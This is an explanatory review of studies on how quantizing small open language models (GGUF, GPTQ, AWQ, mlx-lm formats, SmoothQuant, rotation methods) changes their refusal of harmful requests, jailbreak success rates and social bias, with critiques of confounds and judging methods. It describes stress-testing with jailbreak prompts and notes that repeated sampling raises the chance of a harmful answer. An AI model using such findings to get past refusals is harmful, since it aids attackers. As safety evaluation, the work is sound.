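Kadadekar compared refusals in GGUF, GPTQ and AWQ versions of the same small models. Most GGUF versions refused about as often as the originals except at the lowest bit-widths, while every 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ version refused less often. By the study's main measure, the worst of these 4-bit versions lost about 95% of its refusals. But the GGUF versions ran in different software from the others, so quantization may not be the only cause of the difference.

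The study is a preprint, and its data also appear in a series of self-published technical reports. The one on safety, Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), carries a notice that it has not had formal peer review. (Banterhearts is a research program that runs models on consumer hardware.)

### Models and tests

Kadadekar tested six models: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Microsoft's phi-2 (2.7B), and Mistral 7B. The study covered GGUF levels from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, plus six GPTQ builds and five AWQ builds, because the AWQ software could not handle phi-2's architecture. Including baselines, there were 51 combinations of model and format, which the study calls rows. The baseline for the four smaller models was a 16-bit GGUF file. The two 7B models had no 16-bit version in the test software, so Q8_0 was their baseline, and their results leave out any loss between 16 and 8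 bits.

The GPTQ and AWQ builds all used 4 bits, groups of 128 weights and 128 calibration samples from Wikipedia text, according to Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* (2026), the companion report on text quality. The results therefore cover one configuration each of GPTQ and AWQ.

Each row answered 468 safety prompts:

- 100 harmful requests from AdvBench
- 120 jailbreak prompts, which try to get around a model's refusals
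- 50 TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions
- 198 BBQ questions that test for social stereotypes

The refusal rate covers the first two sets, which total 220 prompts. The models always output the most probable next token and stopped after 256 tokens. A separate set of 735 prompts tested quality on tasks such as summarising, coding and multiple-choice questions. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer.

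### Refusal by format

The headline results come from a program that searches answers for about 15 refusal phrases. By that measure, the models refused the following percentages of the 220 prompts:

| Model | Baseline | AWQ | GPTQ | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_S | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 93.6 | 31.8 | 25.5 | 91.8 | 90.5 | 80.0 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76.4 | 53.6 | 55.5 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 95.0 | 92.7 |
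| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 84.1 | 59.5 | 36.4 | 87.3 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 34.1 |
| phi-2 | 58.6 | no build | 3.2 | 57.7 | 55.0 | 56.4 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 24.5 | 22.3 | 19.1 | 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | about 79 | about 74 | 93.2 | 94.5 | 84.5 | 80.9 |

(The AWQ and GPTQ figures for the two 7B models are reconstructed from the published losses.)

Every AWQ and GPTQ build refused less often than the same model's Q4_K_M file. The extra bits in Q4_K_M can't fully explain this, because Q3_K_S uses fewer bits per rounded weight than either method and still refused more often in all six models.

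Kadadekar calls a quantized model a "hidden danger" if refusal falls by at least 10 percentage points while BERTScore stays no more than 2 points below the baseline. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds meet this definition, with refusal losses of 12 to 68 points. They are the two Llama models and Mistral under both methods, and phi-2 under GPTQ. The four Qwen builds lost 14 to 48 points but don't qualify because their BERTScore fell by more than 2 points. Among the GGUF files, Llama 3.2 1B at Q3_K_S and Qwen2.5 7B at Q2_K qualify, with losses of 13.6 and 12.3 points. Mistral at Q2_K narrowly misses the BERTScore threshold.

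The largest losses are far too big to be sampling error. For Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, the 95% confidence interval is 20.0% to 30.9%, compared with a baseline of 93.6%. The smaller losses are less certain. Banterhearts estimates that the test could reliably detect changes of 18.3 points or more, and three of the 11 losses are smaller than that: the two for Mistral and the one for Qwen2.5 7B under AWQ.

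Kadadekar concludes that good quality scores can't justify skipping safety tests, and the hidden-danger rows directly support this. The preprint's other argument is weaker. It pairs quality measures with safety measures in 36 ways and finds that every pairing correlates positively in some models and negatively in others. But pure noise would produce much the same result, because if the signs were random, any given pairing would have mixed signs across six models 31 times out of 32. Some of the published correlations also use only five to eight data points per model.

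The safety report suggests that Qwen2.5 1.5B kept more refusals under AWQ than the Llama models because its developers used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. But the same model lost 48 points under GPTQ, and the report's analysis of the GGUF results found no significant difference between model families. The report also lists phi-2 as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, without citing a source. This needs checking before anyone uses phi-2 as evidence about how the effects of such training survive quantization.

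Kadadekar limits the conclusions to models of up to about 7 billion parameters and to single-turn prompts in English. The tests do not cover privacy leaks, attempts to extract hidden prompts or multi-turn attacks, and no human checked the labels.

### Phrase matching and model judges

Searching for phrases misses refusals with unusual wording. The study therefore also asked language models to judge the answers, and the results look quite different:

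| Model | Baseline | AWQ | GPTQ | Q5_K_M | Q4_K_M | Q3_K_S | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 91.8 | 75.5 | 62.3 | 94.5 | 90.5 | 93.6 | 82.9 |
| phi-2 | 70.0 | no build | 41.9 | 72.6 | 72.7 | 78.2 | 79.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 91.3 | not given | not given | 91.8 | 92.7 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
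| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.8 | not given | not given | 99.1 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 96.1 |

Mistral's refusal rate in the first table was low mostly because the model tends to hedge, and the phrase search missed most of its refusals. At the Q8_0 baseline, the search found a refusal rate of 23.6%, while the judge found 91.3%. The search is therefore a poor way to measure a loss of 12 or 16 points, which makes the two hidden-danger results for Mistral the weakest of the seven.

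The results of the two methods differ most at Q2_K. Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate fell from 93.6% to 36.8% by phrase matching, but only from 100% to 97.7% by the judge. Banterhearts suggests that the model may have refused in words the phrase search didn't cover, in which case Q2_K left refusal nearly intact. It also suggests that the output may have been too garbled for the phrase search, in which case the judge counted nonsense as refusal. BERTScore for this file fell by 9.6 points, so some damage to the text is likely, but deciding between the explanations would require reading the answers.

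The contrast between formats is clearer in the judge's figures. No GGUF file in the table lost more than 9 points, even at Q2_K, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds with published figures lost between 16 and 44. However, the largest headline loss, for Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ, falls from 68 points to 44, and phi-2's falls from 55 to 28.

Kadadekar names Q5_K_M as the lowest GGUF level that a cautious user should consider, and still recommends reviewing each model. On the judge's measure, the largest change at both Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M was an increase of 2.73 points. Kadadekar ranks Q4_K_M lower because the study's deployment rules rejected one file, phi-2, after its TruthfulQA score improved by 11 points. The safety report estimates that 50 questions can reliably detect only changes of about 28 points. Phrase matching shows a 10-point fall in refusals for Llama 3.2 3B at Q4_K_M, but the judge's refusal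 rate was 100% before and after. The refusal results therefore give little reason to prefer Q5_K_M to Q4_K_M.

The preprint names Google's Gemma 3 12B as the main judge, but the safety report shows that an earlier round used Qwen 2.5 7B. The report's label counts imply that Gemma later relabelled the GGUF answers of the two 7B models but not those of the two Llama models. If so, the 44-point loss for Llama 3.2 1B comes from comparing a baseline judged by Qwen with a GPTQ build judged by Gemma, and the change of judge could explain part of it. Banterhearts warns that comparisons between rounds are approximate. The change of judge can't explain the whole effect, though, because Gemma judged all versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and phi-2, and Qwen2.5 1.5B still lost 16 points under AWQ and 30 under GPTQ, while phi-2 lost 28 under GPTQ.

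Some published figures also disagree. The preprint lists the largest change in the judge's refusal rate for each format:

| Format | Largest change in the preprint | Largest change calculated from the table above |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 16.36 | 9.1 |
| AWQ | 56.82 | 37.4 |
| GPTQ | 51.36 | 44.3 |

For Q2_K, the safety report gives 9.09, which matches the table. The preprint's 16.36 equals the gain measured by phrase matching for Llama 3.2 3B at Q2_K, so it may have been put in the wrong column. The maximums for AWQ and GPTQ could belong to the 7B models, whose judge results are missing from the safety report's tables. If they belong to Mistral, phrase matching greatly understated its losses. The safety report doesn't resolve this, because it gives the range of judge-measured losses as 9 to 62 points in one passage and 16 to 44 in another.

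As a further check, Kadadekar had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers drawn from all 51 rows. Its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9%. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.873. Agreement was 91.1% on AdvBench, 86.1% on the jailbreak prompts and 73.8% on TruthfulQA. The main disagreement was over 371 answers that supplied harmful content with a disclaimer. Claude labelled these as compliance and Gemma labelled them as partial refusal.

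Kadadekar reports that the relabelling moved none of the ten hidden or nearly hidden dangers into another category. This offers limited reassurance, because the published categories are based on losses measured by phrase matching. With the first judges' labels, the three GGUF rows among the ten show losses of only 3.6, 3.6 and 8.4 points, below the study's 10-point threshold. The second judge makes it less likely that one model's odd labelling produced the large AWQ and GPTQ losses, but two language models can make the same mistakes.

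### Format or runtime?

Every GGUF file, including the baselines, ran in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp. Every AWQ and GPTQ build ran in Transformers, a Hugging Face library. Each AWQ or GPTQ loss therefore reflects a change in both format and runtime. Banterhearts acknowledges this in the quality report but doesn't try to separate the two effects. The preprint names the runtimes but doesn't list the problem among its limitations.

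A runtime could affect refusals through the chat template. Ollama normally adds the template automatically, whereas a program that uses Transformers usually has to apply it explicitly. Without the template, a model receives only the user's request as text to continue and may refuse less often at any precision.

Banterhearts' *Technical Report 142 v3* (2026), which combines the quality and safety results, lists each model's own chat template as the prompt format. According to the safety report, the prompts and templates were the same for all formats. These statements describe the intended setup, which may differ from the text each runtime passed to the model. A log of the full prompt from each runtime would show whether it did.

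The most useful control would be a 16-bit model running in Transformers. If Llama 3.2 1B still refused about 94% of the prompts in that setup, the runtime probably didn't cause the GPTQ build's drop in refusals. If it refused about 30%, quantization contributed little to the drop. Kadadekar loaded 16-bit models through Hugging Face to study their internal activations, but neither the preprint nor the safety report gives a refusal rate for them.

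The quality results suggest that more than rounding changed between the two groups. ROUGE-L measures how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Test | 16-bit, Ollama | Q4_K_M, Ollama | AWQ, Transformers | GPTQ, Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, ROUGE-L | 0.266 | 0.297 | 0.524 | 0.539 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ROUGE-L | 0.469 | 0.454 | 0.614 | 0.646 |
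| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ARC | 37.0% | 45.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| phi-2, ARC | 8.0% | 12.0% | no build | 71.0% |

Rounding removes information from a model, so it's hard to see how it could raise phi-2's score from 8% to 71%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the 16-bit score of 8% must partly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Banterhearts also attributes the jump to the format of the answers.

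The ROUGE-L gain of 27 points for Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ is similarly suspicious. The quality tests didn't use the harmful requests from the safety tests, so the gain can't have come from the model answering those requests in full instead of briefly refusing, as the safety report suggests. The quality report calls the gain implausible and attributes it to repetitive text that happened to match the references. GPTQ's output was more repetitive, with the share of distinct four-word sequences falling from 0.996 to 0.848. But ROUGE-L rose almost as much under AWQ, where that share fell only to 0.954.

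AWQ and GPTQ choose their rounded weights in very different ways, yet they shifted the scores in the same direction and by similar amounts. Q4_K_M stayed much closer to the 16-bit results. A difference in runtime or prompt format would produce this pattern. The pattern shows that the AWQ and GPTQ builds differed from the baseline in ways that made even ordinary test scores hard to compare. It doesn't prove that the template was missing, because the two methods also share their calibration text, bit-width and group size, which could explain the similar shifts.

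Comparisons within one runtime avoid this problem. All the GGUF levels ran in Ollama, so the small changes at Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M are still good evidence about those files. In Transformers, Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 59.5% of prompts under AWQ and 36.4% under GPTQ. The confidence intervals don't overlap, and the judge found a gap in the same direction, so the choice of quantization method seems to have affected refusals in that model. In the other four models with both builds, AWQ and GPTQ differed by about 2 to 6 points, and neither was consistently better.

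Banterhearts can't separate the effect of the format from that of the runtime, so its advice never to use AWQ or GPTQ in safety-critical applications goes too far. Kadadekar's narrower point about quality scores is better supported. Whatever the cause, a developer who had deployed these builds with the same software and prompts would have seen good quality scores and missed a large loss of refusals.

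### Changes in refusal wording

Models that refused less often also worded their refusals differently. At 16 bits, Llama 3.2 1B usually began refusals with "I can't assist with". Under GPTQ, its most common opening was "I can't fulfill that", its openings varied more, and its refusals were 68 tokens longer on average. Kadadekar used such changes to build a screening score, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), to identify quantized models that need a full safety test.

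The score uses four features:

- the share of refusals that start with the most common opening
- the number of different openings divided by the number of refusals
- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread more evenly over many openings
- the average length of a refusal

For each feature i, Kadadekar takes the change from the baseline, Δf_i, and rescales its size to a value φ_i between 0 and 1 across the study. The score for a model is the weighted sum

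RTSI = Σ w_i φ_i(Δf_i)

where a feature gets a larger weight w_i if it correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 means low risk, and 0.40 or more means high risk. Llama 3.2 1B under GPTQ scored 0.43.

The screen put 23 of the 45 quantized rows in the low-risk group, and none of the ten hidden or nearly hidden dangers was among them. With only ten cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 72%. Kadadekar also left out one row at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and got the same result. But the features and cutoffs still came from all 45 rows, and Kadadekar warns that the screen needs recalibrating before use with other models or software.

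The best single feature, the ratio of different openings to refusals, identified nine of the ten by itself. Part of its success is arithmetic, because the ratio rises as refusals become rarer, even if the model's wording hasn't changed. A model that always uses the same five openings has a ratio of 5/90, or 0.06, with 90 refusals and 5/20, or 0.25, with 20.

The runtime problem affects the screen as well. All 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds scored above the low-risk cutoff, but a missing or altered chat template could also change how a model words its refusals, so the screen may be detecting a change in prompting rather than damage from rounding. It also saves little work, because calculating the score requires running the model on harmful requests and collecting its refusals, which is already enough to measure the refusal rate directly.

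## Comparisons across more models, methods and sampling settings

Wider comparisons mostly find smaller changes at 4 bits than Kadadekar did. Some models refuse less, some barely change and some refuse more. The best method for one model can be the worst for another.

*Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong et al., 2024) tested GPTQ and AWQ at 3, 4 and 8 bits on Llama 2 7B and 13B and on Vicuna 13B, according to a review of earlier work in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026). The review reports that quantization had no effect in tests of biased income predictions and toxic text. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

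### Nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models from six families. They ran each model at 16 bits, with 8-bit GPTQ and with 4-bit AWQ, at six sampling temperatures. They collected roughly 2,000 responses for each of 161 combinations, about 322,000 in total. A panel of six models judged whether the responses were safe.

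With 4-bit AWQ, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest baseline. Its rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

The study can't be used to rank GPTQ against AWQ, because every GPTQ model was quantized to 8 bits and every AWQ model to 4. If a model did worse under AWQ, the cause could be the method or the smaller number of bits. The study also has no results for GPTQ at 4 bits, where Kadadekar found the largest losses.

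The comparison between 16 bits and 4-bit AWQ doesn't have this problem, and it conflicts with Kadadekar's results, in which all five AWQ builds refused less than their baselines. Those builds ran in different software from the baselines, which could account for some of the gap. The two studies also tested different sets of models.

Prasad and Pal conclude that standard 4-bit and 8-bit quantization can be reasonable for strongly aligned models, but the evidence that weak models suffer most comes largely from SmolLM3-3B. In Kadadekar's tests, a model judge found that Llama 3.2 1B refused every harmful prompt at baseline, yet its refusal rate fell 44 points under GPTQ. Unless the runtime caused that entire drop, a strong baseline is not enough to show that a quantized version is safe.

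### Temperature and repeated answers

Temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token. The model gives every possible token i a score z_i, and the runtime converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At temperature 0, the runtime always picks the token with the highest score. Higher temperatures make the other tokens more likely to be picked, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next.

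Prasad and Pal found that sampling temperature mattered more than quantization. Their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested four models on 876 prompts, shows a similar pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at a temperature of 0 to 23.6% at 1. Yet the share of harmful requests answered across the four models was lowest, at 3.0%, at a temperature of 1. According to the paper, some high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as compliance.

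A low average is less reassuring when an attacker can ask repeatedly. *Q-resafe* (2025) includes a test that generates 49 responses to each request under different sampling settings. If a model had a 2% chance of answering a request each time, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one answer would be 1 − 0.98⁴⁹, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the actual chance may differ.

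Prasad and Pal also tested whether quantization and high temperature together do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The combination usually did not, since their index of the combined effect ranged from −0.195 to +0.045 and was mostly negative.

A simplified example shows why the effects need not compound. Suppose a model can open its reply with only two tokens, one that leads to a refusal and one that leads to compliance. The chance of refusal then depends on how far the refusing token's score is ahead:

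| Lead of the refusing token | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 88% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 60% | 55% |
| −0.2 | 0% | 40% | 45% |

If rounding cuts the lead from 2 to 1, the model still refuses at temperature 0, but its refusal rate at temperature 1 falls by 15 points. If rounding moves the lead from 0.2 to −0.2, the model stops refusing at temperature 0, but its refusal rate at temperature 1 falls by only 10 points. A test at temperature 0 would therefore miss the damage on the first kind of prompt and exaggerate it on the second.

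### Method rankings change with the model

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compares GPTQ and AWQ on the English prompts of MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests. The differences are small:

| Model | Version | Safe answers | Unsafe answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | full precision | 92.9% | 6.9% | 0.2% |
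| Gemma 7B | AWQ | 93.7% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Gemma 7B | GPTQ | 93.4% | 6.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full precision | 83.3% | 16.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ | 80.6% | 17.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ | 78.7% | 19.2% | 1.6% |

Under GPTQ, Llama's share of safe answers fell by 4.6 points and its share of unsafe answers rose by 3.2. Invalid answers account for much of the difference. The standard deviations for Llama's safe answers are about 3 points, so AWQ's apparent advantage over GPTQ could be due to chance. Gemma's small improvements are also within the range of random variation.

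A larger audit covers 66 quantized variants. As Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, summarises it, no method was consistently the safest. The audit's results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B illustrate the problem, with three further methods besides AWQ:

- QUIK extends GPTQ and keeps the most sensitive weights at 16 bits.
- QuIP# transforms the weight matrices before rounding so that outliers are less extreme.
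- AQLM replaces short runs of weights with entries from a learned list, so it rounds several weights together.

At 4 bits, QUIK did best on Llama and worst on Mistral, while AWQ did best on Mistral and lost safety on Llama. At 2 bits, AQLM did better than QuIP# on both models. Only QuIP# was tested at both bit widths, so we can't tell from these results whether a method that does well at 4 bits would also do well at 2.

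The audit describes its experiments as weight-only, but it also says that QUIK rounds activations to 8 bits while the model runs. QUIK's failure on Mistral could therefore come from activation rounding, and its success on Llama could be partly due to the weights it keeps at 16 bits.

### Separating format from runtime and chance

Kaya's own experiments include a 16-bit baseline in each runtime, a control that Kadadekar's lacked. They cover Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Most of the quantized versions ran in mlx-lm, a library for Apple computers, and the GGUF files ran in llama.cpp. Kaya sent llama.cpp the same prompts, already converted to token IDs, so a missing chat template couldn't explain a difference between the runtimes.

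Kaya tested the models in two ways. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer already filled in. In the free start, it received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the answer itself. Each model always generated the most probable next token and stopped after 128 tokens, and a Qwen2.5 14B model judged the answers.

An 8-bit version of each model served as a further control. Under the forced start, even this very mild rounding changed the judge's label on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 10.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. But the changes went both ways, and the overall rate of harmful answers moved by no more than about 1 percentage point.

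At 4 bits, the standard mlx-lm format, which uses round-to-nearest in groups of 64, made one of the three models comply with more harmful requests and another comply with fewer. Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful answers to 24.2% of forced-start requests, up from 18.0%. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8% of the free-start jailbreaks, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious in general and no better at recognising harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

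For Qwen2.5-3B, the effect also depended on the format:

| mlx-lm format | Effective bits per weight | Change in harmful answers, forced start |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, groups of 64 | 8.50 | +0.7 points |
| 4-bit, groups of 32 | 5.00 | +4.1 points |
| Mixed 4-bit and 6-bit | 4.77 | +8.0 points |
| 4-bit, groups of 64 | 4.50 | +6.2 points |
| MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format | 4.25 | −0.7 points |

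The format with the fewest bits had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-3B but the largest effect on Llama 3.2 3B, cutting its compliance with free-start jailbreaks by 16.0 points. AWQ made Qwen2.5-3B give more harmful answers but did not make Llama more cautious.

llama.cpp's Q4_K_M changed neither model when compared with a 16-bit file in the same runtime. This supports Kadadekar's finding that Q4_K_M usually preserves refusals. It doesn't support a general explanation based on file size, because the 4-bit mlx-lm format with groups of 32 also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still made Qwen2.5-3B more harmful.

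To test whether any error of the same size would have these effects, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random noise. Individual versions shifted by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. So the direction of each shift depended on the format's particular rounding errors, which may be why rankings from one model transfer poorly to another.

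The size of the Qwen2.5-3B effect is less certain than its direction. Kaya labelled 400 pairs of answers by hand, without knowing which version had produced each answer, and found an increase of 19.4 points (95% confidence interval 6.0 to 33.4). Many answers were cut off just as they began to comply. Kaya tended to count these as harmful, while the model judge often didn't.

### bitsandbytes without further training

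There appears to be little evidence on bitsandbytes. None of the refusal results above come from models quantized to NF4 without further training, so they don't show whether loading a finished chat model in that format changes its refusals.

The audit of 66 variants found that QLoRA was less safe than methods that only round. However, QLoRA combines NF4 with further training, so the training could be the cause.

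Hua and colleagues list two earlier studies that used bitsandbytes, both to test social bias. Kirsten and colleagues (2024) tested it at 4 and 8 bits, alongside AWQ, on two Llama models and a Mistral model, and found little change on one benchmark and more bias on two others. Zhichao Xu and colleagues (2024), not the team that studied the key-value cache, used it at 8 bits alongside 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ, and found more age bias. The summary by Hua and colleagues doesn't break these findings down by method, so it doesn't show how much bitsandbytes contributed. Bias results also don't show whether refusals changed, since a model can keep declining harmful requests while its other answers change.

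### Bias that refusal tests miss

Hua and colleagues studied bias on a larger scale. They gave 13 sets of questions to ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, each at 16 bits and in five quantized versions, and collected 5.1 million responses. They then counted how many of the benchmarks' bias scores had changed significantly. To test each score, they randomly swapped answers between the original and quantized models 1,000 times and counted how often the swaps produced a change as large as the observed one.

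| Method | Share of bias scores that changed significantly |
|---|---|
| 8-bit round-to-nearest | 2% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 9% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 11% |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest | 12% |
| 4-bit round-to-nearest after SmoothQuant | 13% |

All five versions kept activations at 16 bits, including the one that used SmoothQuant. Going from 8 bits to 4 mattered much more than the choice of 4-bit method. The share of scores that changed significantly also varied by model: 2% for Qwen 2 7B, 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Ministral 8B. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

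The changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it, so they could cancel out in averages. In one set of multi-turn conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even though the overall score did not change significantly. Some of these switches are probably judging errors. Hua and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to label longer answers, and on some datasets only 40 to 55% of the changes it flagged were real.

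Averages across groups hid further changes. Biased answers about men on one benchmark rose by 1.6% over all the models, but by 18.6% in one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5 0.5B. In the GPTQ version of Qwen2.5 14B, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1%.

Quantization was most likely to change uncertain answers. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly a model spread its probability over the answer options, from 0 (all on one option) to 1 (equal shares). Answers scoring above 0.66 changed 10 to 20% of the time, while those below 0.33 changed less than 2% on most datasets. When they trained models to be less certain before quantizing them, more answers changed. This suggests uncertainty is part of the cause, though the training may also have altered the models in other ways.

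Ferrara (2026), in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, tested models including Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B at several levels of compression. The quantized models still refused harmful requests, didn't refuse more harmless ones and still picked the unbiased option in multiple-choice questions. But about 24 to 27% of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes, according to a separate judge model, and this happened in all eight languages tested.

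The prompts didn't ask for generalisations about groups. One came from a landlord whose late-paying tenants included students and middle-aged people, and another asked whether to keep a strict schedule at workshops in Lisbon and Havana. A 1-bit model answered a Russian prompt by claiming that women have more developed emotional intelligence on average.

These figures show that short safety tests can miss a real problem, but they don't show how much of it quantization caused. Ferrara's article doesn't give the rate of stereotypes for the uncompressed models, and if those models stereotyped just as often, the rate would stay between 24 and 27% at every level of compression, as it did. *QuantiBias* (2026), a paper with the same findings, calls increased bias quantization's main side effect. Ferrara is more cautious in the article and says it is less certain that more compression makes a model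 more biased, because the trend depends on which judge scores the answers. Hua and colleagues found that bias moved in both directions, which is also evidence against a general increase.

The case against relying on multiple-choice tests is stronger. The audit of 66 variants included a Llama model altered to remove its refusals, and the multiple-choice safety test couldn't distinguish it from the original. The test is therefore unlikely to detect a partial loss of refusals caused by rounding.

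## Rounding activations as well as weights

Weight-only methods save memory, but the runtime still converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying them by the activations. If the activations are also stored in few bits, the hardware can multiply the low-bit numbers directly, which is faster. Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *SmoothQuant* that using 8 bits for both weights and activations gave speedups of up to 1.56 times and halved memory use.

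Rounding both weights and activations to 8 bits is written W8A8. W16A8 keeps the weights at 16 bits and rounds only the activations. Few people would deploy a model that way, but it isolates the effect of activation rounding.

There is little evidence on safety, and the two most relevant studies disagree. In one, rounding activations to 8 bits made Llama 3.1 8B answer 42% of harmful requests, up from almost none. In the other, the same method barely changed the same model, even though the weights were rounded as well.

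### Why activations are harder to round

GPTQ can offset a known rounding error in one weight by adjusting the weights it rounds next. Activation errors depend on what a user will type, so no method can offset them in advance.

Outlier channels make this worse. Giving each channel its own scale would stop an outlier from making the rounding coarser in other channels, but would remove most of the speed advantage. Each output of a layer is a sum over channels, Σ x_h w_h. If all the activations in the sum share one scale, the hardware can add up integer products and apply the scale once at the end, but if each channel has its own scale, it has to rescale each product before adding it.

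The scale can be static or dynamic. A static scale comes from calibration data and stays the same for every prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a report on training language models, describes dynamic scales, which the runtime computes from the activations as they appear, often separately for each token.

Suppose the largest activation in the calibration text is 8. With symmetric 8-bit codes from −127 to 127, the static step is 8/127, or 0.063. If a user's prompt produces an activation of 12, the quantizer clips it to 8. A dynamic scale would represent 12 exactly, but its step would be a coarser 0.094. For a token whose largest activation is 2, the dynamic step would shrink to 0.016, while the static step would stay at 0.063. Static scales could therefore do more damage on prompts unlike the calibration text. Jailbreaks often contain strange text, so this risk is plausible, but it has not been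 measured.

### SmoothQuant moves the outliers into the weights

LLM.int8() deals with outlier channels by leaving them at 16 bits. SmoothQuant rounds them too, but shrinks them first. It divides each channel's activations by a factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, so the product stays the same until rounding. The factor for channel j is

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

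where X_j holds the channel's activations on calibration text and W_j holds the weights that multiply them. The exponent α sets how much of the difficulty moves to the weights.

If a channel's largest activation is 64 and its largest weight is 1, then with α = 0.5 the factor is 8/1 = 8, so the largest activation falls to 8 and the largest weight rises to 8. A second channel in which both maxima are 1 has a factor of 1, so its values don't change, but its activations are rounded more finely because they share a scale with the first channel's. Lowering the maximum of that scale from 64 to 8 reduces the 8-bit step from 0.5 to 0.063 and increases the second channel's usable codes from 5 to 33.

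This makes the weights harder to round accurately. If one scale covers both channels' weights, its step grows from 0.008 to 0.063. With α = 1, the largest activation would fall to 1, but the largest weight would rise to 64.

AWQ uses the same kind of scaling to protect important weights, whereas SmoothQuant uses it to make the activations easier to round.

### Rotation spreads the outliers out

SmoothQuant is one case of a more general transformation. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, write it as

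WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

where T is any matrix with an inverse. In SmoothQuant, T only rescales channels. *DFRot* (2024) objects that rescaling moves outliers from the activations to the weights without getting rid of them, and works poorly when they are very large.

Rotation methods choose a T that mixes the channels, so that each new channel contains a little of every old one. Consider four activations, (16, 1, −1, 0), and a rotation that replaces (a, b, c, d) with half of a+b+c+d, a−b+c−d, a+b−c−d and a−b−c+d. The result is (8, 7, 9, 8). The table shows what happens with symmetric 4-bit codes from −7 to 7:

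| | Largest value | Step | Values recovered after rounding | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation | 16 | 2.29 | 16, 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| Rotation, then its reverse | 9 | 1.29 | 15.43, 1.29, −1.29, 0 | 0.49 |

Rounding approximately preserves all the values after rotation, whereas without rotation it preserves the outlier and the two small values are rounded to zero. If refusal depended on channels with small activations, rotation might help preserve it too, though this example can't show whether it does.

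The developer builds the reverse rotation into the weights beforehand. Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024) used this method in *QuaRot* to round the weights, activations and key-value cache of Llama 2 70B to 4 bits. Perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its performance on standard tasks.

QuaRot uses random rotations, and some work much better than others. *SpinQuant* (2024) therefore learns the rotation, and reports gains of up to 16.2 points over random ones. Its simpler version changes only the stored weights. A second version, for 4-bit activations or caches, adds rotations computed as the model runs.

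### Floating-point formats

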